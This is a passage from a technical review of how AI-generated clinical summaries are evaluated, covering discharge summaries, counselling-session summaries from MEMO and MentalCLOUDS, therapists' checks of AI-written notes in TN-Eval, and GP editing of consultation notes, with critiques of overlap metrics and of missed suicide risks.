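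In the small clinician check, five clinicians each reviewed a different admission and judged four facts for support and four for matching. They agreed with GPT-OSS on 19 of 20 decisions in each task, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 99%. The support check used ten facts from each label, so it cannot confirm the 18.8%. No two clinicians judged the same fact, so how often they would have agreed with each other is unknown. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), three clinicians checked each statement from MIMIC-III hospital courses. Agreement was 88.5% for single claims from a model's text but only 73.3% for those from doctors' text, which is the kind of text that the 18.8% describes.

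Dua and colleagues also limited the source text to about 5,650 tokens, so for 86 of the 200 admissions they dropped the latest notes, which are the most likely to mention discharge plans. Support was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 admissions with complete notes, so the dropped notes do not explain the low figure. These patients had shorter records, and Alsentzer and Kim found that support tends to rise with the number and length of the notes. The source also left out laboratory results and medication orders stored as structured data. Discharge summaries often list both, and each item can count as a separate fact with the same weight as the main diagnosis.

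### The missing ward notes

MIMIC-III may be the biggest problem. Chung and colleagues describe it as having notes from intensive care along with radiology and cardiology reports, but no notes from other wards or outpatient clinics. Patients often move from intensive care to an ordinary ward before they go home, so the notes in which a doctor would plan the discharge may be missing. Rodrigues and Lopes also found that physicians' notes in MIMIC-III, although the longest on average, were much rarer than nursing notes and radiology reports. By contrast, *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used records from a Chicago hospital that contain more types of notes.

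Two studies, one by Alsentzer and Kim and the other by Adams, Shing and colleagues, looked for this effect and found no correlation between the time a patient spent outside intensive care and the share of unsupported content. This is weaker evidence against the effect than it seems. If most patients spend their last days on an ordinary ward, the notes from just before discharge are missing for nearly all the references, whether the patient was there for two days or ten. Sicker patients may also have both longer ward stays and more intensive care notes, and the two effects could cancel out.

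Records from ordinary wards are a better test. Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?*, studied internal medicine patients at five Japanese hospitals, using free-text inpatient records of each patient's progress. They counted content as supported if a medical professional could easily infer it from those records. Even with this looser rule, 39% of the information in the discharge summaries came from outside the records. Missing ward notes and a strict rule may therefore explain much of the difference between 18.8% and full support, but not all.

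### Unsupported facts that are true

An unsupported fact in the reference may be a decision from the last day, something the patient said, a correct conclusion from several test results or a mistake by the doctor. FairSumEval cannot distinguish these cases, because it gives the same label to facts that are missing from the source and facts that contradict it. Chung and colleagues labelled the two separately, as "Not Addressed" and "Not Supported", because a clinician would respond to them differently.

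The doctor may have learned an unsupported fact at the bedside, but Llama had only the notes, so its 3,603 unsupported facts must be inferences, details that the strict rule rejected, or fabrications. Even the 946 that matched the reference are not necessarily safe, since a guess that happens to be right about one patient's follow-up may be wrong about the next patient's.

Ando and colleagues also traced the origin of the 39% of the discharge summary that was not in the inpatient records. Of this, 43% came from the patient's past records and 18% from referral documents. Only 11%, or about 4% of the whole summary, came from no document, and they suggest that doctors supplied it from memory or by reasoning. Much of what a model would have lacked in these hospitals was therefore already in writing, and a hospital could add it to the source. The doctor would have to add the undocumented 4% by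 editing the draft, which is how Ando and colleagues recommend using such software.

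## MentalCLOUDS: counselling summaries scored by overlap and by clinicians

The transcript of a counselling session contains nearly everything the counsellor and client said, so a counselling summary has a more complete source than a hospital course summary. The transcript does not record what the counsellor noticed or thought, but a model is still much less likely to lose marks for omitting facts it was never given. The difficulty is choosing what matters from a long conversation and keeping the client's account separate from the counsellor's interpretation of it.

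MentalCLOUDS, the benchmark that Adhikary and colleagues published in 2024, has three reference summaries for each session. The researchers scored eleven models with overlap metrics and BERTScore, and five clinicians then rated the best three. The clinicians rated the top two models almost equally. Their comments are more useful because they describe omissions that the scores did not reveal, including at least one summary's failure to identify a client's suicide risk.

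### From YouTube videos to MEMO

The transcripts come from an earlier collection called HOPE. Malhotra, Waheed and colleagues (2021), in *Speaker and Time-aware Joint Contextual Learning for Dialogue-act Classification in Counselling Conversations*, wanted to train software to recognise what a speaker is doing at each point in a session, such as greeting, asking for information or giving an opinion. They transcribed counselling videos from YouTube with a speech recognition program, corrected the mistakes and gave the speakers invented names. The 212 sessions have two speakers each and average about 60 utterances, and most are American.

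In 2022 Srivastava and colleagues added a reference summary for each session and a new label for each utterance, and named the result MEMO. Annotators first separated filler from useful content and then divided the useful content among three counselling labels:

| Label | Client's utterances | Therapist's utterances | Share of all utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient discovery | 3,870 | 2,238 | 48% |
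| Symptom and history | 1,066 | 1,536 | 20% |
| Reflecting | 470 | 913 | 11% |
| Filler | 1,068 | 1,665 | 21% |

The labels do not separate therapist from client. Therapists produced 59% of the utterances labelled "symptom and history", although the history is the client's. The boundaries between the labels are also hard to draw. Srivastava and colleagues give "Any drug or alcohol use?" as an example of patient discovery, but most clinicians would record the answer under history. Three mental health experts reviewed the labels, but the paper gives no coefficient for annotator agreement. For HOPE's own set of twelve labels, Cohen's kappa was 0.72.

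### What public recordings represent

Malhotra and colleagues do not say whether the clients in their videos were real patients or people playing a part. Later researchers have sometimes assumed they were real. *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, for example, uses HOPE as its "real data", in contrast to synthetic conversations.

Similar collections mix real and simulated sessions. *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* uses public videos that include teaching demonstrations and supervised role-plays as well as real sessions, and it warns that the collection was not designed as a clinically validated sample of routine therapy. *MOCC-R1* (2026) separates real from simulated clients using the descriptions that came with the recordings. Its simulated clients are counsellors, graduate students in counselling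 or conference attendees.

Acted sessions may differ from real ones in ways that affect a summary. *Using conversation analysis to inform role play and simulated interaction* describes a comparison of real police interviews with role-played ones used to assess officers. In the role-plays, officers exaggerated the behaviour that would earn them marks. In one, they tried to build rapport by inviting the suspect to use their first names, which officers in the real interviews did not do. A counsellor in a teaching video may likewise ask about suicide in textbook language and get a clear answer. Such an exchange should be easier for a model to summarise than a real one in which the client hints at suicide and then changes the subject. If some of the HOPE videos are demonstrations, results on MentalCLOUDS may underestimate how often the same models would miss a risk in practice.

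Recordings of real clients have gaps too. *CUEMPATHY* (2024) contains sessions between trainee therapists and members of the public in Hong Kong. Staff screened applicants by telephone and referred people elsewhere if they had ongoing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or active substance use. This protects clients but leaves few sessions in which a poor summary could do serious harm. HOPE does include some, such as one in which the client says she last drank that morning.

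### A metric for counselling content

Srivastava and colleagues built a summarisation model, ConSum, and a metric to go with it called Mental Health Information Capture (MHIC). For each counselling label *c*, the metric is:

MHIC(*c*) = ROUGE-1 between the summary and all utterances with label *c*

MHIC compares a summary with the source conversation, so it needs no reference summary. A low score for "symptom and history" would suggest that the summary contains little from that part of the conversation. But like other counts of shared words, MHIC gives higher scores to copied text and barely changes when a summary reverses an answer.

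The metric also favours ConSum. It relies on labels predicted by a classifier, and ConSum receives the same classifier's predictions as part of its input. T5, the general model from which the team built ConSum, does not receive these predictions.

Another step in ConSum could affect risk information. It compares each utterance with the nine questions of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and passes the utterance if the nine similarity scores add up to more than 6. A client's remark that scores 0.9 on the self-harm question and 0.6 on each of the others would total 5.7 and fail, while a vague remark that scores 0.7 on all nine would total 6.3 and pass. As the formula is written, ConSum seems to discard an utterance only if a separate filler classifier also rejects it, so most full sentences should be kept. A bare "no" is more likely to fail both checks. HOPE contains 364 simple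 negative answers from clients, and if one is discarded, the model receives the therapist's question without the client's answer.

On MEMO, ConSum had a ROUGE-1 of 45.4, against 34.2 for the next best model, but it came fourth of six on ROUGE-L. Two experts then rated its summaries on a scale where 0 means unacceptable, 1 acceptable with modification and 2 acceptable for commercial use. The average was 0.94, so by the scale's definitions a typical summary still needed changes. Srivastava and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the summaries were acceptable for use in therapy, and mpathic.ai, a company that supplied experts for the evaluation and planned to use ConSum commercially, recommended deploying it.

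The paper prints summaries of one session that show why. According to ConSum's summary, a counsellor had referred the client for fear of self-harm, the client's father had died by suicide and a sister had attempted it. T5's summary covers tiredness, diet and weight loss but does not mention suicide. ConSum's summary is much better, but it contradicts itself. It first states that the client does not have depression or anxiety, then reports a diagnosis of both.

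T5 also wrote that this client had "no medical condition such as diabetes or stroke", and it used the same words for a different client. Both therapists may have asked about these illnesses, but T5 may also have learned a stock phrase from its training data. If so, a summary can include a negative finding even when nobody asked about the condition.

### Three summaries for each session

MEMO has one general summary per session, while MentalCLOUDS has one for each of the three counselling labels, giving 573 summaries for 191 of the sessions. Each summary draws mainly on the utterances with the matching label. Mental health experts helped write the guidelines and checked the summaries.

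Separate summaries are useful to a counsellor who wants to check a client's symptoms without rereading the whole session. They also test whether a model can sort information as well as shorten it. In the 39 test sessions, however, the average transcript has about 30 utterances labelled patient discovery, but only seven labelled symptom and history and five labelled reflecting. The reference summary for reflecting may therefore depend on how the annotators labelled a few remarks.

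### Eleven models from 2023 and earlier

The eleven models were all open and had no more than about 7 billion parameters. The newest dated from 2023, so the results are now history. Most were general models, such as T5, GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral. MentalLlama and MentalBART had extra training on material about mental health. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for the three models that the clinicians later rated:

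| Model | ROUGE-1, symptom and history | ROUGE-1, patient discovery | ROUGE-1, reflecting | BERTScore, symptom and history | BERTScore, patient discovery | BERTScore, reflecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalLlama | 30.9 | 31.0 | 39.5 | 91.0 | 86.7 | 87.4 |
| MentalBART | 28.0 | 29.9 | 34.5 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| Mistral | 25.4 | 27.5 | 38.3 | 83.1 | 84.5 | 84.8 |

Adhikary and colleagues scored three components with four metrics, and MentalLlama led in nine of the twelve comparisons. Mistral did fairly well on ROUGE but poorly on BERTScore, where it ranked tenth, eighth and seventh of eleven models.

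Some of the published scores cannot be right. For symptom and history, MentalLlama has a ROUGE-L precision of 27.73, a recall of 27.30 and an F1 of 29.55. F1 can be no higher than the midpoint of precision and recall, which here is about 27.5. This limit also holds when the three scores are averages over sessions.

Mistral and Llama-2 have the same problem on ROUGE-L for this component, and several ROUGE-2 and BERTScore values also break the rule. Seven of the models have identical precision, recall and F1 on BERTScore for symptom and history, which is very unlikely to be chance. The same figures appear in Adhikary and colleagues' preprint and in the version that *JMIR Mental Health* published in July 2024. The ROUGE-1 scores are all arithmetically possible, though that does not prove them correct. Small differences on the other metrics are not worth interpreting.

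*Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), a systematic review, cites the study's ranking as evidence that decoder-only models, which have a single network for reading and writing, can be better at summarising than encoder-decoder models such as T5, which have a separate network for each. The study supports this only weakly. The two decoder-only models that did best, MentalLlama and Mistral, had 7 billion parameters, far more than the base versions of BART and T5 they outscored. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are also decoder-only, had the two lowest ROUGE-1 scores for both "symptom and history" and "reflecting".

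### The acceptability scales

Two clinical psychologists and three psychiatrists or other medical practitioners, all with more than ten years' experience as therapists, rated the summaries. Six of their scales run from 0 to 2, and a higher number is always better, so a high rating on "burden" means the summary took little effort to understand.

| Scale | What the clinicians considered | Mistral | MentalLlama | MentalBART |
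|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective attitude | Their overall impression as clinicians | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Burden | The effort needed to understand the summary | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| Ethicality | Fit with their code of ethics | 1.42 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Coherence | How well they could understand the summary | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Opportunity costs | Pros and cons of using it in their own setting | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
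| Perceived effectiveness | How well it would work in their own setting | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The scales come from *Acceptability of healthcare interventions* (Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis, 2017), a framework for finding out how patients and staff feel about a treatment or service. The counselling studies left out its seventh element, people's confidence that they can do what the intervention requires. They also changed the meaning of "opportunity costs", which in the framework are the benefits a person must give up to take part. MentalCLOUDS defines the term as how much a person would benefit from using the summaries, which is almost the reverse.

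The framework also does not define a good score. Srivastava and colleagues cited it as the source of an acceptable range of 0.70 to 1.40, but Sekhon and colleagues left their measures for a later publication. Sekhon and colleagues examined 43 reviews of acceptability research, none of which set a threshold for calling an intervention unacceptable.

None of the six scales measures whether the summary is complete, which is a more basic problem. A clinician could consider missing information when judging effectiveness, but a single effectiveness score cannot show whether a summary was rated low because it left out a suicide assessment or because it was awkwardly written.

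### How much the ratings show

Adhikary and colleagues conclude that Mistral did better than MentalLlama, but the two tied on two scales and differed by at most 0.07 on the others. For perceived effectiveness, the gap was 0.02, with standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.45. The paper reports no significance test, so it is safest to conclude that the clinicians found the two models about equally good. Even a tie suggests that MentalLlama's lead on most of the automatic scores had little clinical value.

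MentalBART provides slightly better evidence of a conflict between metric scores and clinicians' ratings. It scored higher than Mistral on ROUGE-1 for two components and on BERTScore for all three, yet clinicians rated it lower on all six scales, by 0.05 to 0.17.

The study cannot show how well overlap metrics work across all eleven models, because the researchers used those metrics to choose the three that clinicians rated. This saved the clinicians from reading a lot of poor text. GPT-2, for example, had a ROUGE-1 of only 4.1 for reflecting, and its summaries were probably bad. But a model could have been excluded for wording its summaries differently from the references, even if they were clinically useful. Clinicians also didn't rate GPT-J, which had the highest ROUGE-2 for patient discovery. With only three models rated, and two of them nearly tied, a correlation between the metrics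 and the clinicians' ratings would mean very little.

Ratings differed more, and more consistently, between scales than between the top two models. All three models received their highest ratings for ethicality and burden, and their lowest for opportunity costs and perceived effectiveness. Mistral, for example, scored 1.33 for burden but 0.90 for effectiveness. The clinicians found the summaries easy enough to read but were less convinced that they would be useful in practice. Adhikary and colleagues conclude that none of the three models was suitable for clinical use.

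### Hallucination counts

The clinicians also sorted the output for the 39 test sessions into three levels of hallucination. The figures below are averages over the five clinicians:

| Level | Mistral | MentalLlama | MentalBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 30.3 | 29.7 |
| Minimal | 5.1 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Extensive | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The journal's table labels these numbers as percentages, but they are counts out of 39. The percentages in the text are correct. About three-quarters of the cases had no hallucination for any of the models. Mistral had the best acceptability ratings but also the most cases of extensive hallucination, about 11% compared with 5% for MentalBART. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to use general acceptability ratings to measure faithfulness.

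"Hallucination" here covers text that is incorrect, nonsensical or from outside the conversation, so the counts combine inaccuracies with fabrications. They also do not show how many errors a summary had or how serious they were. An invented hobby and an invented denial of suicidal thoughts could both count as minimal. Omissions do not count as hallucinations, so a summary that left out a suicide risk could still be in the best category. Adhikary and colleagues describe the results as reliable performance, which seems generous given that roughly a quarter of the cases had at least some hallucination.

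### Missing negatives and a missed suicide risk

According to the paper's discussion, the summaries were mostly coherent, with a clear beginning and end, even when the conversation was not. But they left out important negative histories, such as a client saying they had no history of suicide risk or substance use. At least one summary did not identify that the client was at risk of suicide.

Even a short clinical summary should keep negative answers, because they are evidence that the counsellor asked. If a note does not mention suicide, the next counsellor cannot tell whether the client denied suicidal thoughts or nobody raised the subject. If a client denies such thoughts in March and reports them in June, the earlier note also shows that something has changed.

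Missing a risk that is present is worse, because a colleague who takes over the client, or the same counsellor after a long break, might not follow it up. The guidance for psychologists and for counsellors in New York treats danger to the client as something to document when it arises, so a note that omits it would be inadequate however well it covered the rest of the session.

Overlap metrics are not good at finding either error because they weight every word equally. If a model reproduces a 100-word reference and omits only the eight words "Denies suicidal thoughts and alcohol or drug use", its ROUGE-1 is still 0.96.

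MentalCLOUDS may make this problem worse by dividing the references into components. If annotators treated questions about drugs and alcohol as patient discovery, as in the example from MEMO, the client's answer belongs in the patient discovery reference. A model that puts the answer under symptom and history, where a clinician is more likely to look, gets no credit for it there.

Adhikary and colleagues do not report how many summaries lacked a negative history, which models produced them or how many sessions included a question about suicide, so the comments cannot be used to estimate an error rate or rank the models. The comments do show that these omissions occurred in summaries from the models with the best automatic scores. A good overlap score is therefore not evidence of safety.

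A better test would be fairly simple to design. Clinicians could mark each question the therapist asks about suicide, self-harm or substance use in a transcript, along with the client's answer. They could then check whether the summary reports the answer correctly, reverses it or leaves it out. They would also need sessions in which the therapist never asked about these topics, because a model that has learned to include a denial in every note would otherwise get full marks.

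### Therapy techniques and the client's own account

The models also failed to identify what kind of therapy the counsellor was using. Counselling notes normally record this because the next session may build on it. In motivational interviewing, for example, the counsellor helps clients work out their own reasons for changing a habit. A human note would describe the main steps and their results, but the models left them out. Adhikary and colleagues found that the models described medical histories and examinations better than therapeutic work.

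This may be partly a problem with the task. None of the labels is for the type of therapy, and therapists rarely name a technique while using it, so the model would have to recognise it from the conversation. But a counsellor would expect the note to include it, and a reference-based metric can check for it only if the reference includes it too.

The clinicians' other concern was that the three summaries often overlapped, mixing the client's history with the therapist's interpretation. In an invented example, a client says, "I have a glass of wine when I can't sleep." The therapist replies, "It sounds as if drinking helps you avoid thinking about the divorce." Under symptom and history, the model writes, "Client drinks to avoid thinking about her divorce." The client never said this and may not agree with it.

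According to Adhikary and colleagues, a client's history can be cited in legal cases as the client's evidence, but a therapist's interpretation cannot. They do not say which country's law they mean, and rules on therapy records vary. But in a dispute over custody of the client's children, the sentence about her drinking could be read as her own admission.

The labels may have contributed to this mixing, since most of the utterances that MEMO classifies as symptom and history came from therapists. Many were probably questions, but any restatement or guess would also have become material for the history summary. A model trained on such references might learn to ignore the distinction.

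Comparing the summary with the transcript could also miss the error. Nearly every word of the sentence about the client's drinking has a basis in the conversation, and a metric that accepts support from anywhere in the source could match the sentence to the therapist's reply. A metric or reviewer would have to check who was speaking to catch the error.

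## Later work on counselling summaries and therapy notes

In the most informative studies since MentalCLOUDS, therapists or psychiatrists checked AI-written text line by line, but few studies have done this. Other researchers have tried to improve counselling summaries by building in more knowledge of counselling, or have scored them for therapeutic qualities such as empathy.

### PIECE: planning a summary before writing it

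Srivastava, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Planning in Large Language Models for Domain-Aligned Counseling Summarization*, argue that mental health experts plan how to use their knowledge before they write a summary. Their system, PIECE, adds a "planning engine" to MentalLlama:

1. As in the earlier system ConSum, a classifier removes the filler.
2. A second filter, similar to ConSum's, compares what is left with the PHQ-9 and drops utterances that score below 50%.
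3. Another component represents the conversation as a graph, with each utterance linked to the next, to preserve its structure.
4. MentalLlama writes the summary, drawing equally on the filtered content and the graph.

The "plan" consists of numbers inside the model, so a counsellor cannot read or correct it.

The researchers used the 191 MEMO sessions and kept a tenth of them, about 19, for testing. Twelve linguistics experts also rated the summaries from 1 to 5:

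| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Relevance | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 47.2 | 16.7 | 33.2 | 3.12 | 3.22 | 3.76 | 3.68 |
| MentalLlama | 47.9 | 16.9 | 35.8 | 3.57 | 3.31 | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| PIECE | 49.6 | 18.6 | 38.1 | 3.73 | 3.39 | 3.72 | 3.75 |

PIECE beat MentalLlama on all three ROUGE scores, but its ratings were only 0.16 higher for relevance and 0.08 higher for consistency, the scale closest to faithfulness. Llama-2 and MentalLlama differed by less than a point on ROUGE-1, yet the linguists rated them much further apart on relevance. In one printed example, Llama-2 wrote that therapy might light "a path back to wholeness" but left out two facts that PIECE included: a GP had referred the client, and she had rated her negative thoughts at 80 out of 100.

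The abstract also reports gains from adding the planning engine to Llama-2, Mistral and Zephyr, but these gains are in ROUGE-L. On ROUGE-2, the engine lowered Llama-2's score by 2.7 points and Mistral's by 1.7.

One clinical psychologist rated PIECE on the six acceptability scales used for MentalCLOUDS. The paper gives an average of 1.20 out of 2, but the six published scores average 0.99. They average 1.20 only if the burden score, 0.36, is reversed so that lower is better. The paper describes higher scores as better, so it is unclear whether the psychologist found the summaries easy or hard to follow.

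The psychologist preferred PIECE to MentalLlama in 56.3% of cases and found negligible hallucination in 75%. Srivastava and colleagues do not report the number of cases, but these percentages would fit 9 and 12 out of 16. Nine wins in 16 is close to chance. The expert evidence for PIECE is therefore much weaker than its lead on the metrics suggests.

The paper's error analysis describes a serious omission in one of PIECE's summaries. The client was anxious about work and about children who, according to the reference, were using drugs. The summary described the client's self-doubt and guilt at length but never mentioned the children. The second filter may be partly responsible, because the PHQ-9 covers symptoms of depression and has no question about drug use or children.

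### Summaries of motivational interviewing

Kumar, Rajawat and Ntoutsi (2025), in *Mitigating Semantic Drift*, scored summaries for therapeutic qualities instead of overlap. They used AnnoMI, a public collection of 131 transcribed demonstrations of good and bad motivational interviewing. Five of their six qualities come from a coding scheme for judging how well a counsellor practises the method, and they added the last one themselves:

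- **Evocation:** drawing out the client's own reasons to change.
- **Collaboration:** working with the client as a partner.
- **Autonomy:** respecting the client's right to decide.
- **Direction:** keeping the conversation on the client's goals without being rigid.
- **Empathy:** understanding the client's feelings and point of view.
- **Non-judgemental attitude:** letting the client speak without criticism.

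Human experts first scored every session from 1 to 5 on each quality. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek then each wrote two summaries of each of 34 test sessions, using different prompts, and the experts scored these 204 summaries on the same scales. Each model also scored all the summaries, and the researchers measured how far the models' scores were from the experts'. ChatGPT came closest when it graded its own summaries, usually within one point. The deviations were largest for Gemini's summaries. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that using the same models to write and grade the summaries may bias the results.

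It is unclear whether the scores measure the summary or the session. The scale defines 1 as a quality that is almost absent from the *conversation*, but one of the grading prompts described the scores as indicating the quality of the *summary*. In one session, a patient with a sore throat worries about losing their job, and the doctor dismisses this as "grand staging". An accurate summary would show the doctor's lack of empathy, so it should get a 1 for empathy if the score describes the session and a 5 if it describes how well the summary captured it. A model that followed the prompt could therefore differ by four points from an expert who scored the session, even if both understood the session correctly.

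If the scores describe the session, close agreement shows that a summary conveys how the counsellor behaved. That could help a supervisor, but close agreement gives little evidence of whether the summary would work as a clinical note. The paper includes all three models' summaries of the sore-throat session. They describe the doctor's manner in detail, but none mentions that the patient had asked for antibiotics or could barely swallow.

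### Therapists' checks of AI-written notes

*TN-Eval* (Shah, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful test of therapy notes so far. Thirteen therapists wrote notes for 50 of the better AnnoMI conversations in the common SOAP format, which has sections for the client's account (subjective), the therapist's observations (objective), an assessment and a plan. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large V2, both from 2024, wrote notes for the same conversations.

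Nine other therapists evaluated the notes, two for each note. They gave overall scores from 1 to 5 and also made smaller decisions using a rubric that five therapists had helped to design. For completeness, they marked which rubric items the note covered, such as symptoms or homework. For conciseness, they marked which sentences served a rubric item. For faithfulness, they checked each sentence against the transcript and labelled any error as "out of nowhere" (a fabrication) or "misinterpreted" (an inaccuracy).

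| Note written by | Rubric items covered | Useful sentences | Faithfulness, sentence by sentence | Faithfulness, overall score | Acceptance, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 29.5% | 75.6% | 87.0% | 4.43 | 2.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.7% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 4.68 | 3.34 |
| Mistral Large V2 | 38.1% | 91.5% | 71.8% | 4.90 | 3.73 |

The evaluators' overall scores rated the models' notes as more faithful than the therapists', but the sentence-by-sentence check found them less faithful, with errors in roughly three out of ten of the models' sentences. An overall score from a qualified therapist was therefore a poor guide to faithfulness. Shah and colleagues think that fluent writing made the evaluators assume the notes were accurate.

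The models' lead on completeness should also be interpreted carefully, because the therapists judged completeness from the note without going back to the transcript. An invented follow-up appointment would therefore count as covering "follow-up". The models' plan sections averaged 78.5 words and included short-term and long-term goals, while the therapists' averaged 29 words and often gave only the next session. If the client had not agreed to any such goals, including them would make a note more complete but less faithful. The rubric also includes homework from earlier sessions and results of standard assessments, and a short demonstration may contain neither, so the therapists' low score doesn't mean that they left out 70% of what mattered.

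The paper's abstract describes a blind test, but its results section says that "the sources are revealed to the annotators". This may be a slip for "not revealed". If the therapists did know the sources, their opinions of AI could have influenced their overall scores.

ROUGE and BERTScore varied too little across the notes to be informative. AlignScore, which compares a note with the transcript, had a correlation of 0.34 with the sentence-by-sentence faithfulness results. Three language models asked for a single faithfulness score did worse, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.22, so they had a slight tendency to give higher scores to less faithful notes.

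Extra training on mental health text did not help here. By an automatic count, a version of MentalLlama covered 24.5% of the rubric items, while the general models covered 35% to 38%. MentalLlama had scored highest in most of the automatic comparisons that Adhikary and colleagues made.

### Errors in psychiatric notes

The other detailed count of errors comes from a different task, rewriting psychiatrists' notes so that patients can understand them. For *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) collected 63 outpatient notes from a German hospital, translated them into English and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them. Three psychiatrists compared the versions and found 134 errors in 20 randomly selected notes, or 6.7 per note.

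Speculation was the most common type of error, with 55 instances in 19 of the 20 notes. For example, an original note recorded that the patient's doctor was going on holiday, and the model added that this "may impact their ongoing care". Some less frequent errors were more dangerous. The model turned "n3", a German code for package size, into an instruction to take an antidepressant three times a day. It changed "No suicidality" to a statement that the patient did not express suicidal thoughts, which is narrower because the original also covers intentions and behaviour. In another note, the patient had trouble setting boundaries with their mother, but the model attributed the problem to the patient's father.

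These figures are poor estimates of error rates for session summaries. The model was asked to keep everything and make it friendlier, which probably encouraged additions and helps explain why the psychiatrists found no omissions. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also old by 2026, and Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues expect newer models to make fewer of some kinds of error.

Studies of AI scribes (software that drafts notes from recorded consultations) report omissions. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often left out psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms reported by the patient. These categories would include a client's stress at home and denial of suicidal thoughts. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* also found that models were weak on personal and emotional information, and that human-written summaries were more correct.

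Evidence from actual therapy is scarce. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* reviewed 92 studies and found that few tested models in real healthcare settings. The conversations in *TN-Eval* were demonstrations with a median length of 1,067 words, which is only several minutes of talk. None of these studies tested 2026 models on notes from full-length sessions with real clients. None counted how often a note omits a suicide risk that came up in the session, or says the client denied such a risk when nobody had asked.

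### How far clinicians agree

*TN-Eval* allows a direct comparison of agreement under its two methods. These are values of Krippendorff's alpha for pairs of therapists evaluating the same notes:

| | Rubric or sentence-by-sentence check | Overall score from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Conciseness | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Faithfulness | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Acceptance | – | 0.15 |

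The therapists agreed so little on the overall scores that even a perfect metric could not match them well. In theory, the highest possible correlation with a set of ratings is the square root of their reliability. If the published alpha of 0.08 is the reliability of one therapist's completeness score, the average of two therapists' scores has a reliability of 2 × 0.08 ÷ (1 + 0.08), or 0.15, and the limit is about 0.38. The language models' completeness grades had correlations of 0.23 to 0.36 with the therapists' overall scores, which are low but close to this limit. The calculation is rough because the alpha may not apply exactly to scores for whole notes.

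Part of the disagreement may reflect differences in what clinicians want from a note. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, psychologists rated AI-written notes lower for succinctness than physicians did, possibly because they wanted more of the patient's story, but the sample was small.

Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, found that experts agreed even less about written feedback to therapists. Their software read transcripts of hour-long therapy sessions with people who had serious mental illness, then wrote one sentence of praise and a few suggestions for the therapist. Three experts compared 30 pairs of feedback texts, one written using the therapy manual and one without it. Their average kappa was 0.15 on which text was more actionable and −0.02 on which was clearer, so they agreed on clarity no more than they would have by chance.

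The two texts in each pair came from the same model and the same evidence, so they may have differed too little for experts to agree on which was better. When experts rated each piece of feedback on its own, both versions averaged between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5 on every scale. Pillai and colleagues conclude that both were good. The raters may instead have been generous, which can't be checked because the sample included no deliberately bad feedback. In either case, failing to predict these preferences would not make a metric bad, because the preferences were mostly noise.

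The result does not apply directly to summaries, because feedback is advice and two good supervisors may advise different things, whereas a transcript can show whether a client reported drinking that morning. Clinicians agree much more on specific questions of this kind. In the same study, two supervisors answered 60 yes-or-no questions about each of ten sessions, such as whether the therapist had set an agenda, and their kappa was 0.71. The psychiatrists who looked for errors in rewritten notes had an alpha of 0.64, slightly below the usual minimum of 0.67. A test of therapy notes should therefore ask at least two clinicians to independently assess individual statements and specific omissions.

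## Consultation notes: metrics tested against editing and reader preference

When software drafts a consultation note, the doctor has to correct it before filing it, and the time this takes is a fairly direct measure of the draft's quality. A consultation is also short enough for an evaluator to hear in full, whereas the clinicians in the Columbia meta-evaluation had to search an average of 24 notes for each summary. Because a consultation is a dialogue, studies of consultation notes come closest to properly testing the metrics that researchers use on counselling summaries.

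### Five GPs and 57 mock consultations

Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, tested 18 metrics in this way. Most of the researchers worked at Babylon, a digital health company. They used 57 mock primary care consultations of about ten minutes each, acted out from case cards. Speech recognition software produced the transcripts, which contain mistakes such as "watery stole" for "watery stool". Ten versions of BART, trained on up to 130,000 real consultations, then wrote the "subjective" section of the note, which gives the patient's own account. The researchers varied the ten versions to get a wide range of errors.

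Five GPs each worked through all 57 consultations, which took them about 30 hours apiece. For every consultation, the GP:

1. listened to the recording and took notes;
2. corrected five drafts while the software timed the work, without knowing that the consulting doctor had written one of them;
3. listed the incorrect statements (inaccuracies and fabrications together) and the omissions, and marked those that could lead to legal liability as critical.

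| Average per note | Consulting doctor's note | Models' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to correct | 96.5 seconds | 136.4 seconds |
| Incorrect statements | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Omissions | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Length in sentences | 16.9 | 21.5 |

The models are long out of date, so the doctors' column is now more interesting. Some of the doctors' errors were real, such as a note recording that a patient's wife and children had been vomiting when only one child had. Others were matters of opinion. In a second note, some of the GPs marked statements as incorrect that the consulting doctor had inferred from what the patient said, but a senior clinician who rechecked the note found nothing wrong with it.

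Agreement among the GPs was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 for both editing time and incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions, because some GPs write down far more than others. The researchers averaged the five GPs' results, which raises the reliability to roughly 0.85 for incorrect statements and 0.75 for omissions, by the formula applied earlier to the therapists' scores.

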